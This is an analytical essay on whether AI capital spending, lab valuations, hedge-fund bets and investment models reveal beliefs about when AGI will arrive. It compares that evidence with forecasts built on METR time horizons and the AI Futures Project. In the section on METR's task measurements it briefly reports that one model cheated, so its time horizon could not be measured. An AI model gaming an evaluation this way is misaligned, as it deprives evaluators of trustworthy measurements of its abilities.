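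Fear is only part of each remark. Pichai also gave an ordinary business reason, that Google could make wide use of the infrastructure even if it overbuilt. In November 2025 he told the BBC that the boom also had "elements of irrationality." Zuckerberg's fear depends on the possibility that superintelligence arrives early. Suppose he thought there was a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance of wasting $200 billion. Spending would make sense if missing superintelligence cost Meta at least $1.8 trillion, since 0.1 × $1.8 trillion = 0.9 × $200 billion. That was nearly the company's market value at the time. So someone who thinks early superintelligence is unlikely could still agree with Zuckerberg if they also think missing it would ruin the company.

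If competing companies all agreed to spend less, one that had been spending only out of fear would be glad, while one with customers waiting would lose sales. Their reactions would be a good way to tell them apart, but antitrust law discourages competitors from making or even proposing such an agreement.

### Investors with an AGI thesis

Some investors say outright that they are betting on AGI, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the essay *2026: This is AGI*. They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and argued that agents able to work for long periods already had it. Their definition sets a far lower standard than doing nearly all cognitive work. They also extrapolated METR's time horizons, and expected agents to reliably complete a full day of expert work by 2028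 and a full year of it, which is closer to AGI in the usual sense, by 2034.

The essay urged founders to build agents that do a customer's work instead of just talking about it. Sequoia can profit from startups that sell such agents even if AGI in the stronger sense is decades away.

Sales don't explain other venture deals as well. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without a product or any revenue. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July. One investor who met with Murati called the pitch meeting absurd because she wouldn't answer questions about the plan. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Servaas Storm cites both deals as signs of irrationality. A believer in AGI might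 reasonably fund Sutskever, whose company is named after its goal. Funding a company that won't describe its plan looks more like copying other investors or trusting a famous founder.

Masayoshi Son told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform for artificial superintelligence within ten years. That October, SoftBank sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.8 billion, and Son later said he had needed the money for OpenAI and other investments. The sale suggests that he was betting on OpenAI itself, since he could have kept the Nvidia shares if he only wanted to profit from data-center construction. Son's announcements are weaker evidence than his purchases. When SoftBank announced a plan to spend up to €75 billion on data centers in France, Evans advised caution because almost none of Stargate, the $500 billion project that SoftBank and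 OpenAI had announced in early 2025, seemed to have happened.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner named his hedge fund Situational Awareness, after his essay. Its assets peaked at $45 billion in early July 2026 and fell to about $10 billion by the end of the month, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Hugh Son, 2026). The fund had borrowed to buy more stock, with reported leverage of up to 400%. If that means four dollars of stock for every dollar of investors' money, a 17% fall in the stocks wipes out about two-thirds of investors' money. When AI stocks dropped, banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell much of its portfolio at a discount to Citadel, a larger investment firm.

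The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. It had gained 439% in 2026 before the crash, as Varun (2026) reports in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*. A dollar invested in January grew to $5.39 and then fell to $1.89, while a dollar invested at the end of June fell to 35 cents.

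Neither the gains nor the crash is strong evidence about Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast. Varun quotes a New Yorker profile that describes the "Leopold trade" as buying shares in data-center suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies. Suppliers profit when companies build data centers, whatever the reason. The gains show that Aschenbrenner foresaw the spending, and to some extent the damage to software firms, earlier than most investors. As the crash shows, a fund with large debts can fail when prices fall, even if its long-term forecast is right.

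Aschenbrenner's new portfolio is closer to a bet on AGI itself. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in a letter to investors dated November 24, he forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and wrote that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way. He favors Anthropic and robots, and expects Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. The fund has stopped borrowing for now. It also isn't taking new money, which makes the letter less of a sales pitch than most, although Aschenbrenner had just lost most of his clients' gains and needed to keep their confidence.

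### Shareholders and lenders

Public shareholders rarely have to give reasons, so the prices they pay are often the best evidence of what they expect. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in its public offering, including the proceeds from extra shares sold to the banks that ran it (Anthropic, 2026). The offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

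| Date | Valuation, $ billions | Annualized revenue, $ billions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (private) | 183 | 5 | 37 |
| February 2026 (private) | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| May 2026 (private) | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| November 2026 (public) | 1,500 | 68 | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in 14 months, but its revenue grew faster, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue. If only their hopes for AGI had risen, they would have paid more. This suggests that revenue growth drove the rise in valuation. It doesn't rule out growing belief in AGI, because investors usually pay a lower multiple of revenue as a company gets larger and has less room to grow. The price is still high at 22 times revenue, and buyers could justify it by expecting several more years of fast growth or by seeing some chance of AGI.

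Lenders have much less reason to bet on AGI. Suppose a bank lends $100 for a year at 6.5% when it could earn 4.5% on government debt, and would recover only $40 if the borrower defaulted. At a 3% chance of default, the loan's expected return equals that of government debt. If AGI makes the borrower ten times more valuable, the bank still gets $106.50, so AGI matters to the bank only insofar as it affects the risk of default.

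In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl agreed to develop a $27 billion data-center campus in Louisiana, mostly with borrowed money. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but Meta also promised a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. Lenders could therefore rely on Meta's advertising profits even if they dismissed AGI. Anthropic's landlords have less to fall back on. By June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin, and its promise to pay allows the builders to borrow, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

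### Imitation and cheap money

Storm argues that the AI race rests mostly on an irrational fear of missing out, which leads investors to follow one another and ignore what companies are worth. Storm also points to circular deals. For example, Nvidia invested in OpenAI, which was planning to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Such a deal can make demand look more independent than it is. Storm also predicted that customers would not pay enough, which looks wrong so far, at least for Anthropic. But heavy sales don't prove that investors weighed likely sales carefully before investing.

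A milder version of the argument is that the hyperscalers had more cash than good uses for it. This fits the early boom better than 2026, because spending kept rising after free cash flow turned negative at three of the four largest spenders. Microsoft reported strong cash flow in October, while some rivals turned more heavily to capital markets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

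Cheap borrowing may have replaced spare cash. Storm reports that big technology firms issued $75 billion of highly rated bonds for AI in September and October 2025, compared with an average of $32 billion a year over the previous decade. JPMorgan expected the companies' own cash flows and the bond market to be able to cover the 2026 data-center bill, but not the more than $1.4 trillion of funding needed in 2030. If lenders become reluctant before then and spending falls while orders and AI progress hold up, that would be good evidence that cheap capital was a cause of the spending.

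### What fund managers get asked

In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of roughly 200 fund managers, 54% said that AI stocks were in a bubble. The next month, 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets. For the first time in about twenty years, more managers said that companies were investing too much than too little, by 20 percentage points. Many investors in these companies thus doubted the spending, which suggests that executives weren't simply giving shareholders what they wanted.

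None of these questions mentions AGI, and no major survey of fund managers appears to include a question about when they expect it. Their answers about bubbles are a poor guide to their AGI timelines. A manager who expects AGI in 2028 could call AI stocks a bubble because competition will eliminate the profits, and one who expects it in 2100 could think the same stocks are cheap because Anthropic's sales are growing so fast. It would be more useful to ask managers how likely they think AGI is by 2030, and how much of their AI stock they would sell if that probability halved.

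## What beliefs would justify the spending?

Without surveys that ask investors about AGI, economists can try to work out what investors would have to believe for their spending to make sense, as Wachter and Wachter did in June 2026. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, instead starts from assumptions about scaling and automation and calculates how much investment they would justify. On its default settings, the justified investment for 2025 was more than 60 times what the five hyperscalers spent that year.

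### From spending to productivity

Economists need a rule for when a company stops buying to estimate its beliefs from its spending, the method known as revealed preference. Wachter and Wachter assume companies keep adding equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover its cost, including the return investors require. This zero-profit assumption is cautious, because companies that expected a profit on the last dollar would have to expect even more from AI.

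In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is the sector's capital and z is its productivity. One more dollar of capital adds (1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) dollars of output a year. Companies stop buying when this falls to 40 cents, which covers a 15% required return and 25% for wear and obsolescence. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, capital also has to rise 2.7-fold before the extra output is back down to 40 cents. The growth in capital therefore reveals the growth in productivity, as long as the required return stays the same.

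The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, so the companies started with 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they spend a total of $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years. If productivity rose by a factor x just before 2024, the total should be

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x]

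The first term in the brackets replaces worn-out equipment in the first year, the second pays for the expansion, and the third replaces equipment from the larger stock in the next three years. Solving for x gives

x = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

In dollars, the companies spend $155 billion on the first year's replacements, $1,047 billion on expansion and $1,250 billion on later replacements.

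The model assumes the whole expansion happens in the first year, but actual spending has risen every year. Supply delays or managers' growing optimism could explain that. The estimate doesn't depend much on the forecast for 2027, although that year accounts for 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, x would be 2.4.

The 2.7-fold rise applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3% of output before the boom. Jessica Wachter stressed this in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026). She said the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly the same factor by 2030, which she thought was rare for such large companies but not unprecedented.

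Wachter and Wachter also apply the formula to each company separately.

| Company | Starting capital, $ billions | Spending 2024–2027, $ billions | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 256 | 700 | 2.0-fold |
| Meta | 124 | 441 | 2.5-fold |
| Alphabet | 124 | 579 | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | 96 | 534 | 3.6-fold |
| Oracle | 20 | 198 | 6.1-fold |
| All five | 620 | 2,452 | 2.7-fold |

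Oracle's figure is high mainly because it started from a small base. Amazon's is low partly because its 2022 spending included a lot of warehouses. So the table doesn't show that Oracle's managers think AI is three times more productive than Amazon's managers think it is.

### Other beliefs that fit the same spending

Wachter and Wachter write that their method "identifies the productivity boom that managers believe has occurred," and that it doesn't establish that the boom is real. The method can't fully identify managers' beliefs either, because they may be spending in the hope of a productivity jump that hasn't happened yet. In the model, if managers see a chance p that productivity will rise g-fold next year, the capital they want grows by a factor of

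[(1 − p) + p × g^(2/3)]^(3/2)

The table shows several beliefs that would each justify 2.7 times the original capital.

| Belief | Size of the rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| It has already happened | 2.7-fold |
| 50% chance that it happens next year | 4.9-fold |
| 25% chance that it happens next year | 10-fold |
| 10% chance that it happens next year | 33-fold |

The first belief is about AI that already exists, while the last is close to a bet on AGI. The formula assumes that a disappointed company can recover the remaining value of its equipment. If it can't, it needs a higher chance of a jump, or a larger jump, to justify the same purchase. Wachter and Wachter arrive at the first belief by assuming that companies saw almost no chance of another jump until 2028. They admit that this is unrealistic, and say that if companies were already preparing for future jumps, the jump that has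 already occurred must be smaller.

Cheaper capital would also lower the estimate. If investors' required return had fallen from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more capital even with no change in productivity, and the implied rise would be 2.2-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

### Bubbles and races

The estimate could be right about what managers believe even if they are wrong about AI and the boom is a bubble. In that case, Wachter and Wachter write, customers would refuse to pay for more AI, share prices would fall, and some companies would miss interest payments or go bankrupt. They write that the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data." Estimates based on the tasks AI can do are also much lower than theirs. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years, whereas the Wachters'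 least optimistic scenario adds about 5% to GDP by 2030.

When a listener to the Capitol Forum call asked whether the paper assumes that the investments are rational, Jessica Wachter agreed that it does. If companies invest without thinking about the future, she said, "that would be a problem for our story." She defended the assumption by arguing that the largest US companies have allocated capital quite well over the past 20 years. The interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed and cited Meta's spending on the metaverse. The model also leaves out government bailouts. Managers who expected a bailout could justify the same spending with a smaller rise in productivity, because taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

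A race can make the formula overstate the productivity growth that companies expect, because each company may be counting on winning its rivals' customers. Suppose two companies of equal size each expect the market to grow by 35% and expect to win all of it. Each builds for a 2.7-fold increase in its own business, since it also expects to take over the other's half. An economist who applied the formula would infer a 2.7-fold rise in productivity, though neither manager expects more than a 1.35-fold rise.

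Wachter and Wachter reply that the estimates for individual companies are high even if each acts as though it will be the only survivor. This shows that each company needs a lot of growth to justify its spending, but not how much of that growth would come from better AI and how much from beating rivals.

Companies can also invest less than their beliefs would justify. Managers may be cautious about risking the company, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. Either would make 2.7 too low. The spending is modest compared with what some AI leaders predict. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. To produce that much, the AI sector would need roughly three more jumps the size of the first. If the hyperscalers' managers fully shared Amodei's view,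 they would have reason to spend much more than they do.

### The 2022 baseline

Wachter and Wachter count all $155 billion of the 2022 spending as AI investment, although some of it paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Suppose only half of it was for AI and the other half continued unchanged. AI's starting capital would be $310 billion, and its share of the later spending would be $2,142 billion. The implied rise in productivity would be

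(2,142/310 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 4.4

This belief looks much bolder only because the same $1,047 billion of added equipment is a larger multiple of a smaller starting amount. In the model, output grows in proportion to capital, so the extra output is also the same. The extra capital is therefore a safer guide to what companies expect than the 2.7-fold figure, which depends on how much of the old spending counts as AI.

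The estimate also depends on how long the capital is assumed to last. An alternative calculation in the paper's appendix assumes that buildings last 20 years and computer equipment lasts five, so only about 15% of the capital wears out each year. The same 2022 spending then implies a starting stock of about $1,033 billion, and the estimated rise in productivity falls to 2.2-fold. But the estimate leaves out xAI and the smaller data-center owners, which makes it too low.

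### Where the scenarios come from

Wachter and Wachter forecast growth by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030, which produces three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by AI by about 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterward, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | 1,186 |
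| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | 3,192 |

In the moderate scenario, the spending boom would end in disappointment even though the first jump in productivity was real. Companies would invest less than half of what they plan to spend in 2027, because they would only need to replace old equipment. The "singularity" is milder than the word usually suggests, since people would still produce most of the economy's output.

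Only the size of the jumps comes from spending data; the 50% chance of a jump is an assumption. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that "nobody knows" whether more jumps will come, and that a coin flip is the best way to model this because 50% is the most uncertain probability. The paper compares the assumption with existing AI forecasts. In March 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2028, and the middle half of the distribution ran from late 2026 to 2031. Four years earlier, the median had been around 2060. The authors limited the window to two years because many industry forecasts run only to the early 2030s, and because such a high chance of a jump every year would eventually make the present value of the companies infinite.

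Maximum uncertainty is a less neutral assumption than it sounds, because the result depends on the period it applies to. A 50% chance of another jump in each of the two years gives a 75% chance of at least one. A 50% chance over the whole two years could also be called maximum uncertainty. With the same spending data, the average gain in GDP across the three scenarios is about 26% if the yearly chance is 50%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probabilities of the scenarios become 81%, 18% and 1%, and the average gain falls to 8.5%.

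For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a jump in productivity. Companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends worth about 1% of their share prices in May 2026. If shareholders require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to AI. Each jump raises productivity by about 170%, so the yearly chance of a jump must be about 4% (7 / 170).

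That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Companies also return cash to shareholders by buying back shares. If dividends and buybacks together came to 3% of share prices, expected growth would be 5% and the chance of a jump 3%. Shareholders might also expect some growth from things other than AI, or accept a lower return.

### Can the result support AGI forecasts?

A study of investment data gives a 25% chance of a "singularity" around 2030, but this isn't independent support for a similar forecast on Metaculus. The 25% is 0.5 × 0.5, and the 50% is an assumption. If the companies had spent half as much from 2024 to 2027, the probability would still be 25%, but each jump would be 1.6-fold instead of 2.7-fold. The authors didn't calculate the 50% from Metaculus, but they used its forecasts to argue that very large uncertainty was reasonable.

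The 2.7-fold estimate does come from spending, and if companies are investing sensibly, it is evidence that they expect their AI business to grow a great deal. It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The estimate treats the spending as a response to AI that already exists, so good coding tools and better advertising could justify that spending. The estimate becomes evidence of a belief in AGI only if something other than the spending shows that managers' beliefs are closer to the last row of the earlier table than to the first.

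### From beliefs to spending

In the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), the amount of investment depends on how AI progresses. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware, and research into better chips and algorithms. The planner aims to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

Spending on hardware and research increases effective compute. The planner uses some of this compute to train larger models, which can do more kinds of work, and the rest to run them as "digital workers." These workers raise output, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more compute. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only new chips. Very rapid expansion is expensive because chip factories take years to build.

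The link between compute and automation is an assumption. By default, AI can initially do 10% of the economy's tasks, and it can do all of them once effective training compute reaches 10^36.5 operations. Automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6 operations, and from there

share of tasks automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − 30.6) / 5.9

where C is effective compute and the logarithm is to base 10. Each tenfold increase in compute thus automates about another 15% of tasks. At 10^33.5 operations, AI can do about 54% of them. The planner can also get more out of a smaller model by letting it compute for longer on each task, up to a limit.

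The tasks that people still do slow growth because, in GATE, different kinds of work are complements. Suppose AI supplies a thousand times as much labor for half of all tasks and none for the other half. With GATE's default settings, the economy's effective labor rises only 2.9-fold if people stay in their old jobs, or 5.7-fold if everyone moves to the tasks that AI can't do. So the planner has a strong reason to automate those tasks too.

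### Why GATE's planner would spend $25 trillion

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in GATE was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. GATE's planner spends most of this money long before AI produces much, to bring full automation forward. Even in the Wachters' singularity scenario, yearly investment is only about an eighth of the $25 trillion.

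Potlogea and Ho attribute much of the result to the value of labor, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. A simplified example shows why this matters more to a planner than to an actual investor. Suppose extra investment today would bring full automation forward from year 11 to year 10, and the extra year is worth $50 trillion. The planner counts the full $50 trillion and discounts it at 5% a year. Investors require a 15% annual return and keep 15 cents per dollar of wages replaced, as in the earlier example with a 30-cent price and a 50% margin.

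| Who decides | Chance that full automation is possible | Value today, $ trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 100% | 30.7 |
| Planner | 50% | 15.3 |
| Investors | 100% | 1.9 |
| Investors | 50% | 0.9 |

The planner who is certain of success would pay $25 trillion for the extra year, while investors with the same view of AI would pay at most $1.9 trillion. A gap between GATE's figure and actual spending is therefore weak evidence that investors doubt AGI.

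Epoch AI built optional settings to make the model more cautious. One reduces the planner's perceived return on research, because companies can't keep all the benefits of their discoveries. Potlogea and Ho found that this barely changed investment in 2025, which isn't very surprising, since the setting applies only to research and the planner still counts the full benefit of running the chips. When they also assumed a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

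In that uncertainty setting, the planner learns nothing about whether automation will stop at 30% until AI passes that level, and then becomes certain that it won't. An actual investor could become more confident much earlier, after seeing a model do well on a new test or hearing from customers.

Several other assumptions push investment up. In the default version, the planner knows in advance that full automation is possible and how much compute it needs. This version also assumes that AI can replace people in physical jobs without the cost of robots, and that no government restricts AI. Some omissions have the opposite effect, such as leaving out technological progress outside AI. When Epoch AI launched GATE, it called the model's immediate jump in AI spending unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative guide. It also says the results are conditional forecasts,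 not its own predictions. The default version has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

Potlogea and Ho admit they don't know why GATE's investment figure is so far above the actual level. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The result is at least a good reply to anyone who thinks no reasonable belief about AI could justify current spending. But it shows only that GATE's assumptions would justify far more spending, and investors may have good reasons to reject those assumptions.

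GATE isn't independent evidence for forecasts of AGI either, because its default compute requirement comes from Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report. Epoch AI replaced her fixed spending path with the planner's choices but kept her rough central estimate of the compute needed. If the planner invests heavily and reaches AGI early, that result partly reflects Cotra's estimate, so a forecaster who already uses her estimate learns nothing new about how much compute AGI needs.

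## Which evidence do investors and forecasters share?

GATE takes its compute requirement from Cotra's 2020 report. Forecasters now have more direct evidence, such as the length of the tasks AI can finish and how much AI speeds up AI research. Investors can see much of this too. But AI developers also have results from unreleased models, and suppliers and lenders see orders and contracts that few forecasters do.

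### What goes into a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's forecasts as of November 10. Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. All of the group's forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will meet a higher standard than AGI, outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks.

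| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff productivity | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in automation | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
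| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | Staff estimates and benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's findings | METR's assessment of Anthropic | February 2027 |

These dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. At least four of the five seem to rely on Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if Anthropic is unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

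In August the group had also started using revenue. It estimated that the leading developer's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index was then rising by about 15 points a year. So a forecaster who guesses that AI will fully automate coding when the leader earns ten times today's revenue would expect that to happen in about a year.

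Investors watch revenue closely too, and their spending affects it. Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026, so a new data center could raise its sales even if its models stayed the same. A forecaster who attributed all the extra revenue to better AI would bring their predicted AGI date too far forward.

Spending also affects these forecasts more directly. The group's model relies on a projection of future compute, and Brendan Halstead, who helped build it, wrote in August that he expected more capital expenditure than the projection assumed. The group also compares actual progress with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Those quantities include data-center construction, so a building boom makes progress look closer to the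 scenario's pace even if no AI model has improved.

Metaculus participants don't have to give reasons, so it is harder to tell what evidence their forecasts rely on. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The 2028 median that Wachter and Wachter cite is probably from an easier question. Metaculus has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, and the strong version requires a robot to assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on such sites often move quickly after major model releases, so participants respond to news that investors also see. They also warn that some participants own stakes in AI companies and may want to influence the result.

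The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In results published in November 2025, Sarma and colleagues report that the experts expected AI to have sizable effects on society by 2040, and that the median expert thought it would be comparable to a "technology of the century." Those effects depend on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so the forecast doesn't give a date for AGI. The results came out a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they can't reflect it.

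### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures AI on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people finish in 4 and 9 hours counts as 6 hours. An AI then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization fits a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as

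P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

P is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%. For example, an AI with h = 40 hours and b = 0.6 has an 80% chance of succeeding at an 8-hour task and a 20% chance at a 200-hour one.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace an experienced employee for a week.

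METR published its latest update on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The horizon grows tenfold a year at the new rate and a little over threefold at the old one.

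Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected slower progress. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't treat the estimate as exact.

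The interval was wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours," with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR couldn't give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks, but they still say in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure."

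Forecasters can rely more on the doubling time than on the horizon itself. The blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every task's human time also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth rate stays the same.

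An AGI forecast depends more on the growth rate than on today's horizon. A work year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. AI would reach a horizon of one work year in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. If the estimate of today's horizon is too high by a factor of 2.3, the earlier date moves only about four months later.

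But the same ratio doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models are now well past this easy stretch, so it can't explain the latest doublings, but it does make the older part of the trend a worse guide to the future.

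Another problem is that much of the work in an economy is not scored automatically. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who thinks AGI needs good judgment could accept every number on METR's chart and still expect AGI much later than 2028.

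### Investors who use the same chart

Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia based their forecast for agents on METR's time horizons. They expected agents to reliably do a day of expert work in 2028 and a year of it in 2034. That implies the horizon doubles about every nine months, which is slower than METR's own trend. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, an AI with the 40-hour horizon in the example above has already reached their 2028 milestone, at least on the kind of task METR uses.

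Sequoia is the clearest example of an investor using METR's chart. The hyperscalers spend far more than Sequoia, but their executives mostly talk about customers and capacity. The chart may therefore influence which startups get funded more than how many data centers companies build.

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. "Better news" means a result stronger than people expected, and each direction is a judgment about that result's most likely effect.

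| Evidence | Who sees it | Do forecasters use it? | Do investors use it? | Effect of better news on AGI date | Effect of better news on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling trends | The public, with a delay | Yes | Yes, mainly AI developers and their backers | Earlier | Up |
| Cheaper training methods | The public, in part | Yes | Yes | Earlier | Unclear, since prices also fall |
| Time horizons | The public | Yes | Some venture investors | Earlier | Up, especially for agents |
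| Other benchmarks | The public | Yes | Some | Earlier | Up for the leader, perhaps down for rivals |
| Speed-up of AI research | Developers; the public gets summaries | Heavily | Some, through Anthropic's filings | Earlier | Up, unless governments step in |
| AI revenue | The public, once companies report it | Yes | Heavily | Earlier | Up |
| Capital expenditure | The public | Yes, to project compute | Yes, to judge suppliers and rivals | Earlier | Up for suppliers, unclear for competitors |
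| Unreleased models | Developers and a few evaluators | Only through summaries | Developers' own managers | Earlier | Up |
| Orders and renewals | Buyers, sellers and some lenders | Rarely | Heavily | Slightly earlier | Up |

Most good news about AI brings AGI forecasts forward and raises investment. The exceptions help distinguish forecasts from investment. A training method that cuts costs tenfold should make a forecaster expect AGI sooner, but it could ruin a company that has just paid for the expensive method. If investment falls after such a discovery, investors haven't necessarily become more doubtful about AGI.

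### What METR saw at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project said METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for its new dates. METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

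METR based its main estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers together was 1.4. Considering all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

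METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is to take 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 2.4 with 3.

Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A forecaster who trusted that model shouldn't have accepted the new number outright. If METR's finding was five times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, the chance should rise from 4% to about 17%. The group concluded instead that its model had probably been wrong, which is reasonable if other evidence also pointed to faster progress. But the February 2027 date in the earlier table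 assumes that the speed-up is 1.7.

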